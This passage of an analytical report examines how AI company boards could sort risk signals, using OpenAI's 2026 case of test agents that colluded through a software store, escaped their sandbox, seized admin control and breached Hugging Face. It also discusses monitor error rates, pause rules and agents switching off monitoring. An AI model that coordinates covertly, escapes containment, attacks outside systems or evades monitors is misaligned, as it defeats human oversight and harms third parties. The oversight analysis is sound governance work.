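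The effect of passing more warnings upward depends on who receives them. BP's safety committee mostly read summaries and could have read a few more specific reports with little extra effort. The staff at Texas City could not have used more warnings until they had cleared their backlog of safety actions. Alarm fatigue is most likely among the people who read everything and decide what goes up, so a board could receive nine excellent reports a year from a safety department that had stopped reading carefully.

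Directors also draw conclusions from silence, which bedside research rarely has to consider. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of trust. False alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, and misses make them less willing to relax when it is silent. People can be very sensitive to misses. When Manzey and colleagues' students could check the monitor, those whose green light was wrong 2% of the time almost never checked while it was green, but those whose green light was wrong 7% of the time checked about 40% of the time. The researchers had told them how often the light was wrong, however, and a director has no such figure unless somebody reviews a sample of the concerns that never reached the board.

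## What OpenAI's early signals looked like before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

A director rarely finds out which warnings staff saw and did not pass on. OpenAI has published part of that record for one incident. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that does a task by itself, running commands and using software. Three times in the previous seven weeks, people at OpenAI had noticed agents doing things the company had not allowed.

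### From a note in May to the break-in in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and use security flaws. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. Each agent works in a sandbox, an environment that should have no connection to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could all fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

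The trouble began earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an agent left a note in the store on May 12 asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store worked as a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some forbidden internet access.

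On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Heavy use by the agents crashed the store late on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had given themselves administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. On July 6, they reported the flaw to the store's developer. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Testing resumed on July 7.

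By July 8 agents had used a different flaw to get back onto the internet and had built a new message board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and on July 17 OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the breach only on July 20, after a separate alert about its internal systems. The July 17 inquiry is good evidence that its senders did not know who the intruder was, because they sent it before anyone was asking what they knew.

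Two outside groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, of whom about 700 joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read almost nothing from before July 7. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in May and the quality of the company's response. So they explain the attack in detail but don't assess whether somebody should have stopped the tests beforehand.

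### OpenAI's account and California's

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It does not name the signals. The wording implies that staff needed hindsight to recognize them, which is the point in dispute.

Some journalists overstated the concession. It was about responding earlier, but The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes it about prevention. The article also states that OpenAI "knew in late May" about agents reaching the internet. One team had seen this, but that doesn't establish whether anyone with authority over the tests had heard about it.

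California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

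Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. These are different failures, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs it had seen. Either would be enough for the complaint, but a company that wants to prevent another incident has to know which one occurred.

His most striking number is the more than 80 times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing. If most of those losses happened before July and managers knew about them, the company had good reason to expect another. But since the attack OpenAI has searched millions of old records of its models' work for misbehavior. If that search turned up most of the 80, the number measures how often agents escaped but not what anybody knew in June. And if dozens of earlier escapes did no damage, staff may have found the record reassuring, as NASA's managers did with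 damaged O-rings.

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He therefore seems to have called the attack foreseeable without seeing the internal messages that would show what managers expected. He also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's own report, its security tool raised the alert on July 19 and the company contacted Hugging Face the next day.

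In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Neither point answers the charge that staff ignored signs. If every lab had identified the problem before July, the attack would have been easier to foresee.

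How foreseeable the attack was also depends on how much of it someone had to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists five things she got wrong even after she knew that an attack had happened. She had expected a few separate escapes, not 1,200 agents working together, and had thought the reported "notes" might just be files that agents occasionally came across. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI's leaders for failing to predict on July 6 what surprised her weeks later. But they didn't need to predict a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents to see that agents that had escaped once might escape again.

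### The two employees' emails

On September 29, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the reporters that no extra security measures followed.

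In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) considers this enough to justify replacing the management, and holding the board liable if it does nothing. A Delaware judge would want to know much more, starting with whether any director had heard of the emails.

The employees did identify a real gap. OpenAI now acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on coding work inside the company, not on research tests like ExploitGym. The executives' reported answer was about the release date, not whether the monitoring was good enough. Linda Ham's answer to the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing had the same fault. A reader can see this fault in the executives' answer without knowing about the Hugging Face intrusion.

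The emails are weaker as a forecast. Nothing in the published account suggests that the employees mentioned a message board, an escape or an attack on another company. The reporters also looked for warnings after the attack, so they would have had little reason to write about an email that warned of something else.

Warnings about security were not unusual at OpenAI. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. An executive who had heard such complaints for four years would have found it harder to pick out these two emails, but would also have had time to find out whether the complaints were justified.

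OpenAI disputes that it ignores its staff. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports Pusateri's reply that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. But these employees had already reached top executives, so a better channel would not have helped them.

### What each group knew

The table shows what people knew on each occasion and leaves out anything investigators learned later. The costs are estimates because OpenAI hasn't published any figures.

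| Signal | What people knew | Who knew | Likely cost of a pause | Had agents crossed a limit set beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, months before July | Two employees thought the monitoring of tests was inadequate | The employees and top executives | A later release | Not as far as the published account shows |
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | An internal team | An interruption in training new models | Yes, the ban on internet access |
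| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call responders | One test run, which OpenAI could repeat | Yes, the separation between agents |
| July 5 and 6 | Agents had taken administrator's control of the software store | Responders and the leaders of incident response | A longer break in hacking tests | Yes, the limits on what agents could control |

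Sidney Dekker would object that a table like this makes seven busy weeks look like a straight line. The list of key events at the end of OpenAI's technical report does this even more. Its 18 entries from before July each describe something agents did, and together they look like an unmistakable build-up. For example, one entry records that agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts on May 26. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone noticed this in May, though it now looks like a rehearsal. The list also leaves out the two early signals that staff definitely saw, the internal team's observation and the June 27 alert, although the report's main text describes both.

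### An alert that staff understood

The responders on June 27 found the right test and correctly described what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how much it mattered.

Their advice is easier to understand given that ExploitGym is a hacking test. Agents taking it are supposed to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity may have seemed fully explained once responders traced it to the test. If such tests had often set off the same tool without doing harm, the responders had even more reason not to worry. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, since OpenAI doesn't mention responders finding evidence of this before July 5.

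But the test asked each agent only to attack one assigned program, and the responders knew that agents were also moving through OpenAI's network and exchanging notes. That was reason enough to seek a second opinion, even without knowing about an attack on Hugging Face.

Stopping the run would probably have cost little. Eight days later, OpenAI went without these tests for about two days while it repaired the store. Suppose a two-day stop costs $500,000 and would prevent any attack on another company, which would cost $50 million. Stopping is then worth it whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%.

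It is much less certain whether a pause would have prevented anything. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, and the break-in still followed within a week. The pause gave responders time to repair the store, but the leaders did not use it to find out why agents were talking to one another. A pause on June 27 would have helped only if somebody had used it to find that out.

The responders may also have had no rule about what to escalate. OpenAI is now deciding which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. This suggests that in June the on-call staff had to decide for themselves what a message board meant.

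The staff already had the alert and the right explanation for it, so more alerts would not have corrected this mistake. They needed either a rule requiring them to stop the run or someone to call who understood how the agents were likely to behave.

### What the leaders did not hear

The late May observation involved a different kind of failure, because the people who made the decisions in July apparently never learned of it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI contrasts what the internal team saw with what the leaders of the July 5 response knew, but does not say whether the team told anyone.

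If the team told nobody, its members may have thought the problem was a technical fault. Some training tasks allowed limited internet access, and OpenAI writes that small configuration errors are hard to avoid in training on this scale, so the team could have seen an agent on the internet as one more setting to correct. If the team did report it and a manager dropped the report, the case looks more like the ones accident inquiries describe. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what the team wrote and to whom.

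By July 5 the responders to the June 27 alert also knew about the message board. Two groups at the company had now seen it, while the leaders handling a serious compromise of the same store did not know it existed. One can make this criticism without knowing about the attack. Anyone who finds that agents have taken over an internal system has good reason to ask whether colleagues have seen them do something similar. An answer from either group would have changed what the leaders thought they were repairing.

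The leaders also had some evidence of their own. Responders had found storage areas that agents had created without permission, and they kept a copy of the store's contents when they took it offline. The company presumably already had the messages in that copy, though a team under pressure to restore a broken service might not read through it.

OpenAI treated the compromise mainly as a security fault and sensibly blocked the flaw the agents had used. It could not have known about the second flaw, which nobody had discovered yet. But the agents had just found a flaw unknown even to the store's developer, which was a strong reason to expect them to find another and to watch them closely when testing resumed on July 7.

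OpenAI also has a written policy that defines levels of dangerous ability, the highest being "Critical". After the attack, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project said that on a plain reading of the policy, the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Johnson's argument relies on what the agents did to Hugging Face, so it can't show that they had reached the Critical level by July 6. OpenAI's leaders could still have asked that day whether the agents had reached it.

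### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. The company claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". They had also been back on the internet for about three days before the breach, which left plenty of time for an alert.

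But this is a judgment in hindsight, like the claim that managers should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI says that for its review of the incident, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches. If the system it now runs includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the same incident it used to improve it. The result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehavior.

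OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every agent would have caught the attack too. The rate matters more in ordinary weeks. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 30,000, including the 1,200 on the message board, and that a monitor catches 90% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

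| | Misbehaving agents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The week of the attack | 1,200 | 1,080 | 288 | 79% |
| An ordinary week | 3 | about 3 | 300 | about 1% |

The same monitor looks excellent in the first week and nearly useless in the second. At half an hour per flag, staff would spend about 150 hours checking the ordinary week's flags and find three real problems. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe cases, so the actual workload is probably much smaller. OpenAI could calculate it by running the monitor on stored records from weeks when nothing went wrong. This should not be difficult, since the company has already searched millions of records for misbehavior.

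On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a tool raised an alert. People investigated, but the test continued. Even a perfect alert would have needed a better response than that. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule could matter more than the extra day of warning.

The monitor may also work less well on newer models. Boone describes two later findings that Bonta cites against OpenAI. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In November it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

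### What is still not public

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the June 27 alert stood out, because the company has not published the other alerts from those weeks. The decision to let the test continue looks careless if such alerts were rare, but much more ordinary if hacking tests set them off every day. If this was the first alert to lead responders to a message board, that was a reason to ask someone more senior, however many other alerts there were.

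The full text, dates and recipients of the employees' emails are not public either. An email that asked for reasoning monitors on hacking tests would be a far better warning than a general complaint about haste. Readers would also need the executives' complete replies, since a remark about the schedule could have been one sentence in a longer answer.

Most of the public record is what OpenAI has chosen to publish. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's new law on advanced AI did not require the company to report the attack. METR's investigators had unusually good access to the agents' records, but OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The lawsuit may bring out more if a judge orders the company to hand over internal messages.

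Current staff may have become less willing to talk. In late September or early October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the firings to the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. The three say colleagues are now afraid to speak up. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to report less.

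The largest gap in OpenAI's disclosures is what its board was told. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review after the attack, but the company has not disclosed whether the committee heard about the internet access in May, the June alert or the employees' emails. It also has not disclosed whether anyone told the directors on July 6 that agents had taken control of an internal system, or that testing would start again the next day.

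## How an AI company's board could sort risk signals

Suppose somebody had told OpenAI's directors on July 6 that agents had taken control of an internal system. The directors would have had to weigh this against other news about risk, which reaches an AI company in four main ways. Automated monitors check what agents do and raise alerts. Researchers test models and report results, such as how many security flaws a model can exploit. Employees raise concerns, and outsiders such as customers, other companies and evaluators send reports.

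Monitor alerts, employee memos, test results and outside reports need different handling. A monitor can raise thousands of alerts before anyone has looked at one, but an employee who writes a memo has usually spent hours with the evidence, so her memo shouldn't wait in the same queue. Test results arrive on schedule, but researchers choose the tests, so the results seldom reveal a danger that nobody had thought of. Outside reports are rare and can expose what the company's own monitors missed. An AI company that hears of a break-in elsewhere should check whether its own agents did it. OpenAI took four days to make that connection in July.

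### A filter for 30 million sessions

Automated alerts are by far the most common risk signal. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI released figures in March 2026 on the monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none set off a highest-level alert.

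The monitor covered coding agents, so its count of zero alerts was almost no evidence about how agents behaved in hacking tests, though a director might have found it reassuring. A board that receives a count of alerts should also ask what share of the company's agents the monitor covers.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 100, the monitor probably catches at least 97% of the kind of misbehavior that employees notice, but if there were only ten, it could be missing a quarter of it. Employees also tend to notice the obvious cases, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch too.

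OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system that uses probes of a model's internal activity first, then AI reviewers and investigators, and finally people. The table uses invented error rates to show how a similar filter would perform if there were 30 million sessions in five months and 200 of them contained misbehavior that somebody with authority should act on.

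| Stage | Real cases passed on | Harmless cases passed on | Real cases left | Harmless cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | | 200 | 29,999,800 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Quick automated screen | 95% | 1% | 190 | 300,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Slower AI reviewer | 90% | 0.3% | 171 | 900 | 16% |
| Safety staff | 90% | 5% | 154 | 45 | 77% |
| Senior safety group | 90% | 10% | 139 | 5 | 97% |

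The safety staff receive 1,071 alerts, or about seven a day. If each takes half an hour to check, one person could check them all and still have time for other work. But if the AI reviewer passed on 3% of harmless cases instead of 0.3%, the staff would get about 61 alerts a day, which would take more than 30 hours to check. A company could therefore overwhelm its safety staff by making a small change to software that its directors don't know about.

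The filter loses 61 of the 200 real cases, although no stage misses more than 10% of the real cases it receives. Someone at the top would have no way of noticing the loss, because 97% of the cases that reach her are real.

The loss could be smaller than in the table, which treats each stage's mistakes as independent. If every stage missed the same cases, the filter might lose only 20. But those 20 would have something in common, such as agents that did harm without writing down their reasoning, and the company would miss that whole type of case.

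Even this strict filter leaves 139 real cases in five months, or more than 330 a year, while a board committee might have time for nine. People below the board who can fix the problems have to handle nearly all of these cases, and the directors need a different kind of information.

### Which designs have evidence behind them

Companies and their critics have suggested several ways to keep a filter like this trustworthy. Few have much supporting evidence, and none has independently verifiable results from an AI company.

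| Design | Status at AI companies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers fixed in advance | Anthropic has thresholds for what models can do; OpenAI is writing triggers for escalation | Long use in industrial control rooms |
| A pause unless staff show that an alert is false | OpenAI has adopted it for severe alerts | No published results |
| Trends and disagreements sent to the board | A proposal | Accident histories |
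| Random checks of dismissed alerts | OpenAI audits ordinary traffic | Standard sampling theory |
| A written reason for every refusal | A proposal | Experiments in which giving reasons reduced hindsight bias |
| A direct line from safety staff to directors | California law requires a version of it | Accident histories |

Accident histories are the weakest kind of evidence here because they can show that a board lacked some piece of information, but not how often other boards had that information and ignored it.

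### Triggers fixed in advance

A company sets triggers by deciding, before a test begins, which events will require which response. For example, if an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test, the on-call staff must tell the head of security within an hour. This prevents people who are busy and want to carry on from redefining a surprise as routine, as NASA's managers did with the foam strike on Columbia.

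In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI names three kinds of behavior that its new triggers will cover: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls. The agents did all three in July. The triggers are sensible, but a list written in April might well have left out the coordination, and the next incident may involve something missing from this list. A company could add a rule that staff report any behavior they can't match to the list to the next level up. It should also run each new trigger on old records to see how often it would have fired in a quiet month.

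Triggers also fail when people can dispute whether a model has set one off. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how far its models can automate AI research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data, so the disagreement was not simply due to a lack of access.

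Whether an agent reached the internet is a yes-or-no question, but two informed groups can argue for months over how much a model speeds up research. For thresholds that depend on this kind of judgment, a board could decide beforehand that a credible dispute counts as a crossing. This would produce more false alarms, so the response should be something less disruptive than a halt, such as a fuller review.

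Companies can also move their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Companies have good reasons to revise a threshold that is hard to apply, but someone who already knows a model's results can, even unintentionally, set the new one just beyond them. Directors could insist on approving every change and on seeing the latest results measured against both the old and new thresholds.

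### A default to pause

OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund faced the night before the Challenger launch, when he felt that engineers had to prove the shuttle wasn't ready. The people who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong. An agent's run is also much easier to restart than a launch, so a mistaken pause usually does little harm.

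The word "false" leaves a gap in the rule. The June 27 alert about suspicious network activity was true, and responders explained it correctly. Someone in their position today could still call it a false positive by arguing that agents in a hacking test are supposed to look suspicious. OpenAI could close this gap by defining a false alert as one where the reported activity either didn't happen or had written permission.

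Agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m. UTC on July 11. One of Hugging Face's servers disclosed its internal configuration three minutes later, and by 5:04 the agents had posted working credentials on their message board. A responder alerted at the moment of the upload who took the full half hour would have paused the agents a minute after the credentials were posted. The rule therefore depends on alerts about earlier, milder behavior. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when the people it pages don't answer.

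Staff who receive many alerts may learn to declare them false at minute 29, even without being dishonest. A tired engineer who has seen forty harmless alerts will find the next one easy to explain, and her explanation lets everyone go back to work. Whether the rule survives this depends on how often it raises false alarms, a number OpenAI hasn't published.

Who can end a pause matters just as much. In early July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI now plans to specify who approves a restart. A useful rule would require that person to write down what caused the alert and what has changed since, and to pass the decision to someone more senior if she can't.

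### Trends and disagreements instead of single alerts

A board that can't read 330 cases a year could read a one-page summary of them each quarter. The page could give the number of serious alerts per million sessions, the share of agents under monitoring, how many serious cases have stayed open for more than a month, and who decided to leave them open. The definitions have to stay the same each quarter, and staff shouldn't be able to drop a measure without telling the directors. BP's safety committee lost track of overdue inspections when later reports no longer included them.

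A falling alert rate is easy to misread as progress, though. If an AI company has 1,000 alerts in 30 million sessions, the rate is about 33 per million. If sessions double and alerts stay at 1,000, the rate halves. The models may be behaving better. But three former OpenAI safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which would also lower the rate. Directors can tell these explanations apart only if somebody regularly tests how much misbehavior the monitor catches.

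Averages can also hide a local disaster. The company-wide alert rate would hardly change if agents in a single hacking test started cooperating. So whatever the trend, the board should hear about each case of a few kinds of event, such as agents gaining administrator control of an internal system or attacking another organization. If these happen more than a few times a year, that frequency is itself important information for the board.

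Disagreements are more useful to directors than alerts because directors can recognize a dispute between two groups of experts, such as the one over Challenger's O-rings, without understanding the technology. If a manager refuses the safety team's request for a pause and the two still disagree after a week, the company could require each side to write half a page for the directors.

People may avoid the procedure by agreeing, for example because a manager who controls promotions has made it clear that he doesn't want disagreements on paper. Staff could also send up every quarrel about a deadline. Directors could watch for both problems by tracking the number of disagreements reported. A large company that reports no disagreements about safety for a year almost certainly has some that nobody wrote down.

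### Checking what the filter threw away

In the invented filter, the safety staff dismiss 872 alerts, 17 of which are real. If a second person rereads 100 of these at random, she will find about two real ones on average, but about one time in eight she will find none. Finding two would suggest that roughly 17 of the 872 were real, though the true number could be as high as about 60. This estimate is rough but far better than none, and the rereading takes 50 hours.

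A reviewer who rechecks dismissed alerts shouldn't know that her colleagues dismissed them. The company can mix them with alerts that staff passed on, so that she judges each one fresh. In the Duluth study, not telling people about the flood changed their judgments much more than any instruction did, and withholding colleagues' decisions may help for the same reason.

Random checks work badly further down, where the AI reviewer dismisses almost 300,000 flags, of which 19 are real. Someone who rereads 1,000 of them has about a 6% chance of finding at least one real case. The company would do better to plant test cases, for example by staging 100 episodes of misbehavior and counting how many reach the safety staff. Boeing did something like this when it left objects in aircraft for inspectors to find.

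OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic, simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents among the ways it evaluates its monitors. Planted cases are limited because staff can stage only misbehavior they have thought of, and before May 2026 few people would have staged a message board inside a software store. Such checks are still worthwhile because monitoring at AI companies has had gaps.

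### Writing down why

The least demanding of these designs is a rule that anyone who turns down a safety request must write down why. Two or three sentences would be enough to cover what they knew, why they turned it down and what would change their mind. At two minutes each, writing reasons for all 872 dismissed alerts would take 29 hours over five months.

People who have to give a reason may notice that they don't have one. The OpenAI executives who answered worries about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule might have noticed this. A dated refusal also gives people an occasion to revisit the question, which nobody did with the plant's cooling pump.

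The note matters most if something goes wrong, because investigators usually have to reconstruct a decision from memories that the outcome has distorted. If the on-call staff had written on June 27, "Tool fires on most hacking tests, agents confined to the store, will recheck Monday", a reviewer could check whether the tool did fire that often. She might conclude that the decision was reasonable, or that the staff had never checked whether the agents were confined. Either way, she would be judging what they thought at the time. Including a rough probability would make the note more useful.

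Lawyers may object because a plaintiff could use a written refusal to escalate a warning as evidence. California has already sent OpenAI subpoenas, and managers who expect their notes to appear in court will write vague ones or decide matters by phone. However, Delaware's judges look at whether directors tried in good faith to oversee the company, so a record of considered refusals could help the directors even if it embarrasses a manager. Staff may also start pasting in the same reason every time, and a reviewer who sees "within expected behavior" 400 times will know that the rule has stopped working.

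### A direct line to directors

All of these measures fail if executives block warnings from reaching the board. A direct line lets safety staff reach a director without asking their managers. At Blue Bell, the board depended on the chief executive to report what he had done about listeria. An employee with a direct line might have told the board sooner.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Warnings can reach the board this way, but slowly. OpenAI's internal team saw agents on the internet about seven weeks before the attack, so a quarterly summary could easily have come too late.

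Directors who hear from an employee also need somebody to check the claim. If they forward it to the executive responsible, it returns to the management the employee was trying to bypass. A committee could keep a small budget for outside engineers, or ask an evaluator who already works inside the company. It would also have to avoid rehearing every argument an employee has lost, perhaps by requiring employees to try their managers first unless they have a reason not to.

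Anonymity offers limited protection. If six people know about a secret model, the executives can probably guess who wrote a report that mentions it. Safety staff will use the line only if they expect to keep their jobs afterwards, and many at OpenAI now have reason to wonder whether they would.

### The dispute over three dismissed employees

The three former employees who warned about monitoring are Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. They addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise the company.

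Korbak, Balesni and Wang write that they stayed within their job mandates. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during the investigation, when OpenAI was still working out its policies "in real time". Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. He writes that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, a program manager, had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end her access, but it hadn't done so when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about a secret technique behind one of OpenAI's models.

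OpenAI gives a different account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader's internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The same leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

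The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. It may have a good reason, since employers often avoid publishing details about people they have fired. The employees also have an incentive to describe their conduct favorably. Balesni writes that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and Korbak writes that nobody put anything in writing.

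OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies", while the employees say the policies were still taking shape and ask the company to set out how staff may work with outsiders. The Safety and Security Committee should be able to settle this part of the dispute easily, without publishing any secrets, by comparing the dates of the policies with the dates of the messages. If the policies came later, the employees have a strong complaint. If OpenAI had written clear policies beforehand and the three had read them, most of the employees' case would fail, but their complaint about how the company handled the firings would remain.

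A board could prevent some of this by requiring a committee of directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or works with outside evaluators. The rule would slow the removal of someone who really was leaking, and an employee who expected to be fired might raise a concern to protect himself. But the committee would hear perhaps a few cases a year, and other employees would know that an executive they had criticized couldn't fire them without its approval.

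### When secrecy splits up the evidence

OpenAI had reasons to worry about sensitive information, because AI companies have secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. These companies often let employees see only what they need for their work, which can also stop reviewers from putting separate pieces of evidence together.

Suppose the odds that agents are planning an attack start at 1 to 1,000. Three teams each hold one piece of evidence that is ten times likelier if an attack is coming. Each piece alone raises the chance to about 1%, so each team reasonably carries on. Somebody who saw all three would put the chance at about 50%, provided the pieces are independent. A later inquiry would find three warnings in the files, even though nobody had ignored one.

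Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that secrecy kept the leaders of its July response from hearing about the message board. Being busy would have been enough to keep them from hearing about it, and stricter limits on information would raise the chance of the same thing happening again.

A company could give a few reviewers permission to read across all its secret projects. This helps only if they know what is going on in each project, and each extra person with full access might leak secrets or have an account stolen. An easier and safer way is to keep a shared list of odd behavior with the secrets removed. An entry such as "Agents left messages for each other in a software store" reveals nothing about how a model works, and a responder in June could have found it with a search. Project leaders would still decide what to enter, so the reviewers would have to check some projects themselves.

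Keeping secrets from directors is harder to justify, because they owe the company a duty of loyalty and no one else can overrule the executives. A board that agrees not to hear about certain models has given up overseeing those models.

### Committees above the safety teams

OpenAI has two bodies for this work. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Above it is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety independently of management. When OpenAI reorganized the committee in 2024, it said the committee could delay a model's release. That power alone would not have covered July's tests, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that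 OpenAI never meant to release.

Anthropic's arrangements cover internal use more directly, since its August risk report includes a review before the company uses a new model internally. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report breaches to a designated officer. Reports about that officer's own conduct go to members of the board, which gives staff a limited way to reach the board directly, of the kind described above.

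Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the response when a model reaches a threshold. The legal duty of oversight belongs to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, who must divide their time among AI safety, search, advertising and the company's other businesses.

None of the three companies has published enough to show how often these bodies have stopped anything. A committee that has never delayed a model may have had good models to review, or it may have approved whatever it was given.

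### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to disclose more to the public and regulators rather than to their own directors. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws in the table, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the White House commitments.

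| Measure | When | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
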